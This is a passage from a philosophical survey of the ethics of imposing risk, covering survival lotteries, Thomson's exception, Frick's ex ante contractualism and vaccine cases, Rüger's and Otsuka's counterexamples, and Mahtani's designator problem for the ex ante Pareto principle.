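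Records from Europe suggest that even very heavy losses were far lower than the story requires. According to Lafayette College's *Staggering Statistics*, only 14% of the fliers assigned to the American 100th Bomb Group in May 1943 reached their 25th mission. If the risk was constant, the group lost 7% to 8% of them on each mission, and not all of those losses were deaths, so one-way planes would have had to carry at least thirteen times the usual load to save lives.

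If the quota is a single flight with a 75% death rate, the story works and is a cleaner example than Harris's lottery, because all the fliers face the same danger whatever their habits. After the draw, though, a flier assigned a one-way flight would much prefer his original 25% chance of survival.

A wartime government can also reduce the number of deaths by moving danger from some people to others. Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, discusses how bombs were redirected during the Second World War. A government might confuse the enemy into bombing a sparsely populated suburb instead of a crowded city district. Suppose this lowers each city resident's risk of death from 0.3% to 0.1% and raises each suburban resident's risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. Fewer people will die, but the suburban residents' prospects are worse, so ex ante Pareto does not apply. Burri treats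 the case as a possible exception to the rule against harming innocent people without their consent, and asks whether redirection showed equal concern for everyone.

Someone might argue that this was to everyone's advantage before people knew where they would live. The same would be true of almost any sacrifice of a few people for many, so a defender of survival lotteries needs a rule about which earlier advantages count.

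### Thomson's exception

Thomson gave such a rule in *The Realm of Rights*. She kept a general prohibition on killing but allowed an exception, which Kowalczyk quotes, under two conditions. First, the person who will die and the people who will live must belong to a group, and it must once have been to every member's advantage that this person later be killed, whoever it turned out to be. Second, "the only thing that has since changed" must be that it is now clear who this person is. The exception is a special case of resolute choice, the policy of carrying out the plan that was best at the start.

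Suppose that six workmen draw lots each morning to decide which five work on the main track and which one works on the side track. Before the draw, each has a 5/6 chance of working on the main track, so if a runaway trolley comes, turning it will lower each man's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6. That afternoon, a bystander at the switch sees that the man on the side track is Carl, who shouts at him to leave the switch alone. The exception still permits the bystander to turn the trolley, because the only change is that everyone now knows it is Carl. The heavy man on Thomson's footbridge never drew lots with the workmen below, so the exception does not permit pushing him.

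Organ removal is harder to bring under the exception. A healthy patient and five dying ones rarely belong to a group that once faced the same risks. Thomson's view that losing one's organs is a worse death than organ failure also makes the lottery less advantageous, but with four people saved by each donor, the donor's death would have to be at least four times as bad as death from organ failure to cancel the gain. If everyone in a town faced equal risks and the operation were painless, the exception would seem to permit the town's doctors to kill a healthy patient who was begging them to stop. For a deontologist, this makes the patient's protection depend too much on medical statistics.

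By 2008, when she published "Turning the Trolley", Thomson had changed her mind even about the bystander at the switch. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, sets out Thomson's new argument, which adds a third option. The bystander can turn the trolley to the right, killing a workman, or to the left, killing himself, or he can let the five die. Thomson holds that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force another person to make it. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right. Morality does not require him to give up his own life, so he may let the five die. If there is no left-hand track, the bystander can no longer sacrifice himself, but Thomson does not think this entitles him to sacrifice the workman.

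Shaver (2011) reports in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that Thomson had despaired of explaining why one may turn the trolley but not push the man, and came to think there was nothing to explain. She still thought the driver of the trolley may turn it, because he would otherwise kill the five himself. Kamm disagrees with her about the bystander. Suppose the driver has been thrown from the trolley and lands next to a switch. If he did nothing, he would now only be letting the five die, but Kamm thinks he may still turn the trolley. She also thinks a driver still at the controls may not save the five by toppling a man off a bridge. If she is right, whether one may kill depends partly on how one does it, and not only on whether one would otherwise be killing or letting die.

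Kowalczyk takes Thomson to have moved away from her earlier view by 2008, but her new argument does not clearly refute the exception. It treats the workman as someone forced to bear the burden of another person's good deed. Carl's position differs because the same practice gave him a five-in-six chance of being saved. One could accept the argument where strangers are involved and keep the exception for people who share a risk. But Carl might reply that he never agreed to the practice, however good it was for him.

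### Consent and expected advantage

What was good for Carl is distinct from what he agreed to or would have agreed to, though the two are easily confused. Suppose that three fliers at the Pacific base each face a single flight with a 75% death rate. Joining the draw would double each man's chance of survival, so all three have the same expected advantage, but they differ in whether they consent. Doyle signs up, which is actual consent. Price is unconscious in the infirmary but will have to fly next week and would sign up if he could, so his consent is hypothetical. Quinn refuses because he thinks it is wrong to fly to certain death.

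Actual consent is the most familiar of these grounds. Singer suggested that people could apply to join the survival lottery as a mutual benefit society, and that members who knew what they were agreeing to could hardly complain of unfairness if they were selected. But people can usually withdraw their consent, as when a patient who has agreed to surgery changes his mind on the way to the operating theater. If members of the society could do this, most of those selected presumably would, and the scheme would collapse. If they could not, doctors would be killing people who were refusing at the time, because of an agreement they had signed years before. Consent can create binding duties, as it does in contracts, but it is much less clear that anyone can give up the right to refuse to be killed.

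Hypothetical consent seems to avoid the problem of asking people for their consent. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) starts from an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. One objection is that consent she never gave is not consent at all, just as water that might have been there doesn't help a thirsty person. Another is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Enoch calls this second objection the Transitivity Argument, and applied to Price it goes as follows.

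1. Entering Price in the draw is permissible because he would agree to it.
2. He would agree to it because it doubles his chance of survival.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, the first holds because of the third.
4. So entering Price is permissible because it doubles his chance of survival.
5. So his hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

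If the argument is sound, what Price would say is at most evidence that the draw is good for him. Enoch cites *The Realm of Rights* among the works that contain this line of thought, and the citation fits the way Thomson bases her exception on people's advantage.

Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent still sometimes matters, because autonomy involves two concerns, which he calls non-alienation (living in keeping with one's deepest commitments) and sovereignty (having the final say). What a person would agree to can show whether a treatment fits those commitments, so hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation. It cannot serve sovereignty, because a person who wasn't asked has had no say.

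Suppose that Quinn were unconscious as well. His odds would be the same as Price's, but a commander who knew him would have a reason to leave his name out. Here hypothetical consent adds a reason beyond expected advantage, though it is a reason against entering Quinn. That reason may itself be part of expected advantage. Kowalczyk counts a loss of autonomy as a harm, and on that view the draw may not improve Quinn's prospects.

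People like Price would agree because of the odds, so their hypothetical consent seems to add no justification beyond the odds themselves. Many objections to killing are based on sovereignty, and hypothetical consent cannot answer those either. Burri, for example, bases rights against interference on each person's authority over their own body and mind, and Setiya's appeal to autonomy in the suitcase case seems similar. So when the agent cannot ask anyone, a better prospect has to justify the killing without consent.

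The strength of that justification may depend on where the uncertainty came from. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand justify a lottery to its losers only if they could easily have won. A coin toss meets this condition, but a rule that favors whichever of two people was conceived on an even date does not. Even if nobody knows the dates, the loser could not easily have won, because a person conceived on another day would almost certainly have had different genes.

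The bystander can tell Carl that he could easily have drawn a place on the main track that morning. The town may not be able to say something similar to a donor in Harris's lottery. The computer could easily have picked someone else, but the donor may have genes that made heart disease very unlikely, even if nobody knew this when the town adopted the scheme. The town could tell him that, as far as anyone knew, the lottery had improved his chances of survival, but he could reply that he was in little danger before it began.

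## Mass vaccination: when a risk can be justified to each person

A donor in Harris's lottery can object that his odds are no longer good, since the doctors now know whom they are about to kill. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gives weight to this objection but still holds that people's prospects matter. He thinks an agent may expose people to a risk of death when this is in everyone's interest, but must be able to justify each step to every person when taking it.

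Frick builds on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, which concern what it would do to someone in their position. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Scanlon therefore compares one person's complaint with another's and never adds complaints together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) repeats his example of Jones, a worker lying on the floor of a television transmitter room and suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save Jones is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. However many millions are watching, no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so the broadcast should stop.

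Contractualists disagree about how to measure complaints under uncertainty. Ex post contractualists look at outcomes, so if a policy is sure to kill someone, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even though nobody can yet say who it is. Ex ante contractualists look at prospects, so a complaint about a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Scanlon first held the ex post view but, as Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, later changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

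### Three vaccines

In Frick's main example, a virus is about to kill a million young children, and we can produce only one vaccine. In one version the choice is between Vaccines 1 and 2, and in another between Vaccines 1 and 3. The values in the table follow Rüger, who sets death at 0, life in full health at 10 and life with one paralyzed leg at 8.

| | What happens | Expected value for a child |
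|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralyzed for life | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children live in full health; 1,000 known children die because the vaccine cannot work for them | 10 for most; 0 for the 1,000 |

About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, very probably between 900 and 1,100, and the probability that nobody dies is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. The death toll is therefore almost the same under Vaccines 2 and 3, but under Vaccine 3 everyone knows in advance which children will die.

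Ex ante and ex post contractualists both prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because each doomed child would lose a life worth 8 points under Vaccine 3, while each of the others would lose only the 2 points between full health and a paralyzed leg under Vaccine 1. They disagree about Vaccine 2. Ex ante contractualists think no child has a complaint against it, since it is better than Vaccine 1 for every child by an expected 1.99 points. It would still be better for each child if life with a paralyzed leg were 99.8% as good as life in full health. Ex post contractualists think the health authorities should choose Vaccine 1, even though it leaves a million children with a paralyzed leg, because under Vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die and lose 8 points.

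Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, agrees with Frick that this is the wrong result, since it seems acceptable to immunize children against serious nonfatal diseases even if the vaccine will kill a few of them. The difficulty extends well beyond vaccines. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Frick argues, in words that Rüger quotes, that the ex post view does not distinguish "we know that someone will die" from "there is someone whom we know will die".

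### From one child to a million

Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a single child, Clara.

1. If Clara were the only child with the virus, a guardian who cared only about her should choose Vaccine 2.
2. If the vaccine then failed, she would have no complaint against that choice.
3. When a million children have the virus, Vaccine 2 still gives Clara the same prospect.
4. Only personal reasons count, and the other children's gambles have no effect on hers.
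5. So Clara has no complaint against giving everyone Vaccine 2, and neither does any other child.
6. So the policy is justifiable to each child.

The authorities can tell every child, including one who is dying, that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to any child if they had chosen Vaccine 1.

The argument for pushing a suitcase needed only the better-chance principle. But Clara's guardian has to weigh harm to a leg against a small risk of death, which requires judging how bad each outcome would be.

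Ex post contractualists reply that the policy differs from Clara's private gamble because it was certain that someone would die. Frick finds this asymmetry odd because it would strengthen Clara's complaint about her own death on the grounds that someone else would have died if she had lived. As Suikkanen explains, Frick thinks this is a hidden form of aggregation, which combines the complaints that different people would have in different possible outcomes. The independence of the gambles also supports Frick's view, since no other child would have been worse off if the vaccine had worked for Clara.

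An ex post contractualist can instead reject the second step by arguing that the wrongness of an act depends on what it actually does to people. The guardian might then decide correctly and still have done something wrong if Clara dies. Clara would have the same full complaint whether she was alone or one of a million, so the asymmetry would disappear. But on this view, nobody could know whether vaccinating a child was wrong until the child had recovered or died.

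### The best available information

An agent could make many harmful acts look like good gambles for everyone by knowing as little as possible. As Kowalczyk notes, Frick therefore requires that people's prospects be based on the best available information. This resolves Pleasant's case of the forgetful doctor. Because the records are available, the patient with the genetic disorder has a 75% chance of successful surgery, whatever the doctor remembers.

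The requirement also lets Frick answer an objection in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*. In the essay's example, an agent knows which six people are at the scene but not which one is on the bridge, and runs up and pushes with closed eyes. If ignorance were enough to justify the push, the agent could make the killing permissible by closing their eyes. But the agent could easily open them, so Frick can treat the person on the bridge as someone in plain view, whom the push is certain to kill.

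But agents do not have to find out everything. Frick considers a vaccine that will not work for certain children because of their genes, and only a very expensive test could identify those children. He thinks the authorities may vaccinate without the test, "given justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend".

This limit matters, because the test could make things worse for every child in prospect. Suppose the test is free, exactly 1,000 children have the gene, and Vaccine 1 is still the only alternative. Without the test, each child's prospect is worth 9.99. With it, the authorities would know which children had the gene, and those children's complaints of 8 would outweigh the others' complaints of 2, so everyone would get Vaccine 1, worth 8. Before the test, then, it is in every child's interest that nobody carries it out. Frick can reply that the authorities could not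 justify skipping a free test to a child it would have saved. But that means the authorities must sometimes follow a plan that is worse for everyone in prospect.

### Testing a scheme one stage at a time

Scanlon originally rejected ex ante contractualism because of rules that are good for everyone in advance but bad for some people once applied. One such rule would force a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research saved enough lives, the rule would improve everyone's prospects, yet it seems plainly wrong to force anyone to take part.

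Frick's response is the decomposition test. It applies to any scheme that involves several voluntary acts, and it works as follows.

1. List the acts that the scheme requires.
2. For each act, work out everyone's prospects from the best information available when the agent has to perform it.
3. Compare the strongest complaint against the act with the strongest complaint against the alternative.
4. Reject the scheme if any of the acts fails, even if the scheme as a whole was in everyone's interest at the start.

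In an invented alternative to Vaccine 2, a computer picks 1,000 of the million children at random. Doctors kill them to make a serum from their blood, and the serum restores the other 999,000 to full health. Before the computer picks, each child again has a 99.9% chance of full health.

| | Vaccine 2 | Serum lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the scheme | Worth 9.99 to each child, against 8 for Vaccine 1 | Worth 9.99 to each child, against 8 for Vaccine 1 |
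| Next act | Injecting the children, when nobody knows whom the vaccine will fail | Killing 1,000 children whom everyone can name |
| Strongest complaint against that act | None, since it is still worth 9.99 to each child | 8, against complaints of 2 if the doctors use Vaccine 1 instead |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

After the injections, the virus kills the unlucky children without any further choice by the doctors. In the lottery, a doctor has to inject Clara after the computer has drawn her number. She then has a very strong complaint against the injection, which will kill her, even though the draw was in her interest that morning. Thomson's exception would let the doctor rely on that earlier advantage, but Frick's test does not. Kowalczyk compares the test to sophisticated choice, in which people plan around what they expect to do later.

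The test can reject the serum lottery just by comparing losses, because the other children would survive with Vaccine 1. Harris's original lottery is harder to reject, because the donor, Y and Z all stand to lose their lives, and Scanlon lets numbers decide when the strongest complaints on each side are equal. To protect the donor, contractualists must argue that being killed for one's organs gives a stronger complaint than being left to die of organ failure. Scanlon offers some support for this, since he counts a lack of control over one's own body among the reasons for rejecting a principle. Still, the test only keeps a constraint in force at every stage, so the constraint itself needs a separate argument.

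Automation might also get around the test. If a sealed machine drew the 1,000 children and killed them, switching it on would be the only voluntary act, and it would be worth 9.99 to each child. Frick could reply that the doctors have to justify leaving the machine on after the draw. But if nobody can stop the machine, the scheme seems to pass the test.

### How Frick differs from Hare

Frick's article appeared a year before Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* and, as Kowalczyk notes, contains a similar argument. Both philosophers move from acts that affect one person to acts that affect a group, and both think it matters a great deal that an act gives everyone the best prospect. The decomposition test does not forbid the push in Opaque Footbridge, because the push is a single act that the agent performs before anyone can know who is where.

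Hare thinks that when the suitcases open, the agent is merely free not to push, whereas Frick thinks that the new knowledge changes people's prospects and so gives someone a stronger complaint. Frick therefore avoids Setiya's objection about duplicates and strangers. Once the agent can see that a particular stranger is on the footbridge, the push is certain to kill that stranger, however little the agent knows about the stranger's life. Hare argues against constraints, while Frick's test protects them from schemes that would override them at a later stage.

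### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger thinks contractualists should reject Frick's view because it gives too much weight to whether anyone can identify the victims. Suppose doctors have tested all million children and found exactly 1,000 whom a vaccine cannot save, but a computer failure has erased the names. Frick would allow this vaccine, although he forbids Vaccine 3. Now suppose there are two such vaccines, each certain to fail a different group of 1,000. The authorities choose one at random and then recover the names of the children it will fail. The ex ante view apparently implies that they should switch to the other vaccine, whose victims are still anonymous. Rüger objects that this would be an unnecessary second lottery that arbitrarily favors one group of children over the other.

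His main counterexample is about a villain with 26 hostages. Zeta is in a box of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are in boxes of extra-heavy glass. The agent must choose whether the villain fires at Zeta's box, killing her, or at the other 25. If the agent refuses, everyone dies. The extra-heavy glass would stop the bullets, but the debris would permanently disfigure the 25 and leave each with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. Contractualists will save Zeta, because a loss of 10 is far greater than a loss of 0.5 and they do not add up the smaller losses.

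In the second version the boxes are opaque, and neither the agent nor the hostages know who is in which.

| | Each hostage's prospect | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the box of ordinary glass | 1/26 chance of death, 25/26 chance of full health | 9.62 |
| Fire at the other 25 boxes | 1/26 chance of full health, 25/26 chance of disfigurement | 9.52 |

An ex ante contractualist must now let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. With 21 hostages the two options would tie, and with fewer the agent should spare that person. So the number of people who would suffer the minor harm determines whether someone dies, even though no individual's harm gets bigger. Rüger regards this as the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid.

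Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", and he has a reasonable defense. The number of hostages matters to each of them because it affects that hostage's own risk. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, nobody suffers a loss so that others can gain more in total. Rüger's figures may also make the verdict seem worse than it is. Few people would accept a 4% risk of death to avoid being disfigured, but anyone who would refuse treats disfigurement as a loss of less than 0.4, and for that person the better prospect is the one in which everyone lives.

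The remaining difference, between clear and opaque boxes, is harder to defend. Rüger points out that Frick cannot defend it by saying that a particular person is already in the ordinary box and has no chance of surviving the shot. When the computer lost the children's names, there was also a fact about which of them were doomed. Steuwer's version of ex ante contractualism gives such facts full weight, and the comet cases will test it.

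### People who bear only the risk

Unlike ex ante Pareto, ex ante contractualism covers acts that improve some people's prospects and worsen others', and some of its results in these cases are hard to accept. Suikkanen discusses an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which one of 100 laborers is certain to hit a hidden mine. Only you can find and remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The explosion would be ten times as bad for the laborer as the pneumonia would be for you. Discounted by the 1 in 100 chance of being the one injured, each laborer's complaint is a tenth as strong as yours, so ex ante contractualism permits you to stay in bed.

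Frick discusses a miner, Gareth, who will die in a collapsed shaft unless his employers spend their entire safety budget on rescuing him. They could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Gareth, because each of the others would have their risk reduced by only two percentage points. If there were a million other miners, lowering their risk would save 20,000 lives on average, but Gareth's complaint would still be the strongest. Frick agrees that the theory goes too far here. He adds that general well-being is a separate, noncontractualist consideration that can override what the employers owe to Gareth.

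Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could also appeal to total well-being, for example to justify Vaccine 2. He suspects that a theory that needs this much supplementing is not worth much. Considering total well-being does not help with the glass boxes, because 25 losses of 0.5 total 12.5, which outweighs a single loss of 10. He also thinks Frick misjudges the ex post view in the smaller case. The probability that the safety measures would prevent at least two deaths is only about 60%, so an ex post contractualist does not have to act as though two miners were sure to die.

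In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why someone harmed by a permissible risk is owed compensation for the whole injury. He calls this the callousness objection. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses his left arm to falling airplane debris. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so about ten will be hit. Ex ante contractualism permits air travel because each person's risk is tiny. But if Jeb's complaint was only about that risk, the theory would justify only a discounted payment, perhaps one dollar for an injury that would take a million dollars to make good.

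The decomposition test suggests a reply. Refusing to pay Jeb is a further act, and by then everyone knows who has lost an arm. His complaint against the refusal is much stronger than any passenger's complaint about a slightly higher fare. However, a farmer who lost an arm to lightning would need the money just as much. The reply may therefore explain why people should help Jeb, but not why air passengers in particular should pay.

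### Counting the harm and the risk together

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. On his proposal, people judge a principle after its effects are clear, as on the ex post view, but each person may object both to the harm suffered and to the risk of living under that principle. He borrows an example from James Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun does not fire, and about the harm as well if it does. Likewise, a child given Vaccine 1 can object to a paralyzed leg and to having faced certain paralysis. An unlucky child given Vaccine 2 can object to dying, but to having faced only a very small risk of death. If risks count heavily enough, the child given Vaccine 1 has the stronger objection, so Vaccine 2 should be chosen.

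Suikkanen does not say how heavily complaints about risk count, but Rüger's values allow a rough estimate. Suppose the complaint about a risk equals *w* times the harm multiplied by its probability. The total complaint is then 2 + 2*w* against Vaccine 1 and 10 + 0.01*w* against Vaccine 2, so Vaccine 2 is permissible only if *w* is more than about 4. At *w* = 4, with a six-chamber revolver, Smith's complaint if he survived the game would be two-thirds as strong as a complaint about being killed. Suikkanen could choose another way of measuring risks, and regards it as an advantage that some version of the view can match any plausible set of verdicts. But because of this flexibility, someone who is undecided cannot use the view to choose between the vaccines.

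The alternative in Rüger (2020), *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, is more definite. One may choose an option over another if the expected strongest complaint against the other option is at least as strong as the expected strongest complaint against the chosen one. With *n* children, the expected strongest complaint against Vaccine 2 is 8 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), because a loss of 8 occurs if at least one child dies. The strongest complaint against Vaccine 1 is about 2. So Vaccine 2 is right for one child and for 200 children, but from 288 children upward the authorities must use Vaccine 1. Each child's prospect is the same in a small village as in a large one, yet the size of the village determines whether the children keep the use of both legs. Rüger objected to Frick's view because it made the right choice depend on the number of hostages, but his own view makes the right choice depend on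 the number of children.

Ex post contractualists also disagree about whether equal expected losses deserve equal treatment. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes a choice between firing a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a person and destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Each option has a one-in-six chance of killing one person, but Zameska would destroy the box, because if it is empty, the agent owes nobody a justification. This gives an ex post contractualist a reason to favor the person known to be there, though someone who turned out to be in the box might find that reason hard to accept. The argument is not about Frick's view, and it does not separate the vaccine cases from the suitcase cases, since everyone in them certainly exists.

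### Ten unconscious patients

The virus, not a person, kills the unlucky children under Vaccine 2, so a deontologist can accept the policy and still refuse to push a suitcase. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* partly narrows this difference with a case in which a doctor has ten patients in comas. Nine of them have a fatal disease, and the doctor does not know which one is healthy. A drug would save the nine and kill the healthy patient. Giving it to all ten lowers each patient's risk of death from 90% to 10%, as pushing would for ten people in suitcases with one on the footbridge.

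Surely the doctor should give the drug, even though it will kill someone. Ex-post deontologists cannot say that this is permissible simply because it is in everyone's interest, since the push is too.

Deontologists could say that pushing the suitcase uses the person inside it. If the healthy patient had never been in the hospital, the drug would still have saved the other nine. But if the suitcase on the footbridge had been empty and too light to stop the trolley, pushing it would have saved nobody. This difference is real, but it supports a narrower constraint than many deontologists want, one that forbids using people as a means and allows some killings that are side effects.

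Another difference is that the doctor can treat the patients one at a time. Each dose affects only the person who receives it, and a guardian who cared about nobody else would ask for it. Frick's argument about Clara therefore applies directly. The lever affects everyone at once, and A is more likely to survive because B or C may stop the trolley. So the fourth step of the argument, that other people's gambles have no effect on one's own, is false in the suitcase case. Hare tries to avoid this problem by dividing the push into separate acts that each affect one person. But even without that division, pushing gives A the better prospect, so someone who measures complaints only by prospects has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

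The essay argues further against allowing the drug but not the push. A train is about to dump toxic sludge on five people. The agent can push a sixth person off a bridge so that the sludge hits and painlessly kills that person instead. If the agent waits, the sludge will hit the five, and everyone will then forget who was where. A medicine given to all six would save the five and painfully kill the one who had been on the bridge. If the agent may give the medicine but may not push, the permissible option is dominated in outcome, because the same person dies in greater pain and nobody is better off.

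Frick's information requirement partly solves the problem. If the agent can write down the name of the person on the bridge before everyone forgets, that information is available, and the medicine becomes as hard to justify to that person as the push. If no record can survive, the problem remains. An ex-post deontologist can avoid the problem by forbidding the medicine as well, but then it is hard to see how the doctor could be allowed to save the nine patients.

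## A comet over California: known, unknown and undetermined victims

Giving the drug to all ten coma patients lowers each patient's risk of death from 90% to 10%. But one of the ten is healthy, and the drug takes "the healthy patient" from no risk to certain death. Both statements are true, so anyone who applies ex ante Pareto has to decide which descriptions of people to use when judging whether an act improves everyone's prospect. Contractualists have the same problem when they measure complaints, and Steuwer approaches it through three cases that the philosopher Michael Otsuka devised.

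### Dust, Wheel and Guns

In each case, a comet is bringing the United States a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the government acts. One way to stop it will release a hazard over Florida that causes Bob Johnson, a resident of Boca Raton, to lose a leg. The alternative endangers California's forty million people instead.

In Dust, a cloud drifting over California is harmless to everyone except one person, whose genes make it lethal. Nobody knows who that person is. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian, and nothing before the spin determines whom it will hit. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

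| | Risk to each named Californian | Expected deaths | Probability that someone dies | Is anyone already sure to die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100% | Yes, the person with the gene |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100% | No |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63% | No |

The probability that none of the *n* = 40 million guns fires is the product of their individual chances of not firing, (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is very close to 1/*e*, or 36.8%. The probability that exactly one fires is almost the same, and the probability that exactly two fire is half that, 18.4%. Subtracting these from 100% in turn gives the 63% probability of at least one death, then 26% for at least two and 8% for at least three.

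The one-in-forty-million risk differs in kind between rows. In Dust it is only a credence, a degree of belief that reflects how little the government knows. In Wheel and Guns it is also a chance, which would remain even if the government knew everything about the world up to the moment of acting. Similarly, a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads before someone tosses it, but once it has landed under a hand, 1/2 is only the credence of people who haven't looked.

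Bob is an identified victim, while the Californians who may die are statistical victims, meaning that we know only that some of them will be harmed. In Dust the statistical victim is already a particular person, but in Wheel no one is the victim yet.

Steuwer thinks the government clearly should sacrifice Bob's leg in Dust. A contractualist who discounts complaints by credence, as Frick does, has trouble explaining why, since each Californian can complain only about a tiny risk, while Bob can complain about the certain loss of his leg. Adding up the tiny complaints would help, but it would also let millions of football viewers outweigh Jones in the transmitter room. Otsuka points out that the small complaints in Dust reflect what will happen to one real person, who will die, while no viewer will suffer anything like Jones's pain.

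Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in Wheel too. An ex post contractualist can agree, because someone will certainly die there as well. In Guns, the natural way to extend the ex post view is to rank people by how badly they fare in each possible outcome. "The worst-off Californian" can then complain of a 63% risk of death, "the second worst-off" of a 26% risk, and so on.

Steuwer objects with a case he calls Gas, in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California. As in Wheel, the expected number of deaths is one, and each Californian faces a one-in-forty-million chance of death. But in Gas even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million complaint, so an ex post contractualist who protects the Californians in Wheel has to let the government release the gas. The ex post contractualist could avoid this only by adding up forty million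 tiny complaints, but then the football viewers' complaints could be added up too. Zameska, who denies that equal expected losses call for equal treatment, could accept this result, but it weakens the ex post contractualist's charge that the rival view neglects statistical victims.

On the ex post view, whether an act is permissible can also depend on which authority decides. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger, and the antidote has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing each person. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the probability that anyone dies is about 1%, so the antidote may be justifiable. If the state decides for everyone, the probability is 63%, so the antidote may not be justifiable. The state could then be forbidden to do what every county may do, although each resident's prospects are the same either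 way.

### One person, two prospects

In Dust, the same person has a tiny risk of death when identified by name but is certain to die when identified as "the Californian with the gene". Mahtani (2020) argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that this can happen in almost any choice under uncertainty.

The puzzle goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus, without knowing that both were the planet Venus. A Greek looking at the evening sky could rationally believe that Hesperus was there without believing that Phosphorus was. People's beliefs and credences about an object can therefore depend on how they designate it.

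Mahtani's main example is a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of medicine. Reception tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is late, but Penelope does not know which surname belongs to whom. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose is worth 4, and no dose is worth 0. If she gives the full dose to Ms Smith, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 5, which is better for both than the 4 they would get from splitting it. But Ms Smith gets 10 and Ms Jones gets 0, so splitting is better for Ms Jones. Whether giving away the full dose is better for both patients therefore depends on which names Penelope uses for them.

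The suitcases have the same structure. Let the three people in Opaque Footbridge be Anna, Ben and Cora.

| Designator | Probability of survival if the agent pushes | Probability of survival if not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Cora | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The person on the footbridge | 0 | 1 |
| The person nearer the trolley | 1 | 0 |
| The person farther from the trolley | 1 | 0 |

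The top three rows and the bottom three rows are about the same people. Pushing improves the prospects of Anna, Ben and Cora, but not the prospect of the person on the footbridge, who is one of the three. Mahtani's argument applies to this case as follows.

1. A person's prospect, as ex ante Pareto normally understands it, depends on the agent's credences about what will happen to that person.
2. These credences can depend on how the agent designates the person.
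3. So a person's prospect can depend on the designator.
4. Ex ante Pareto tells agents to compare people's prospects, but it does not tell them which designators to use.
5. So the claim that pushing is better for everyone is incomplete until someone supplies the designators.

Mahtani concludes that the principle is not fully defined. This also explains why Hare and Pleasant reached a stalemate over consent, since they consult the same people under different descriptions.

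### Which names count?

"The person on the footbridge" picks out a real person, just as "Anna" does, and anyone can turn the description into a name by deciding to call whoever is on the footbridge Frank. How much the agent knows about the person under each name can't matter either. Someone might look into the footbridge suitcase and tell the agent all about its occupant's childhood and friends without giving the occupant's name, and the agent would then know far more about Frank than about Anna. Mahtani thinks that choosing one set of designators as the right one is itself a moral choice, and that the principle loses its appeal if it depends on such a choice.

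She considers two repairs that avoid it. Both use what she calls admissible sets, in which each person has exactly one designator and the decision-maker knows this.

On the subvaluationist reading, an option is better for everyone if it comes out better under at least one admissible set, which is far too weak a condition. Suppose the suitcases are open and the agent can see Anna on the footbridge, but somebody has rolled a die behind a screen. Let "Red" name Anna if the die shows 1 or 2, Ben if it shows 3 or 4, and Cora if it shows 5 or 6. Let "Green" name Ben, Cora and Anna in the same three cases, and let "Blue" name whoever is left. These names cover everyone, and each is equally likely to refer to Anna, so pushing raises the probability of survival from 1/3 to 2/3 for Red, Green and Blue. The principle would therefore require the agent to push Anna, even though she is in plain view. Names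 assigned in this way can spread any total evenly over everyone, so any option with greater expected total welfare counts as better for everyone. Mahtani rejects this reading because it turns the Pareto principle into a form of utilitarianism.

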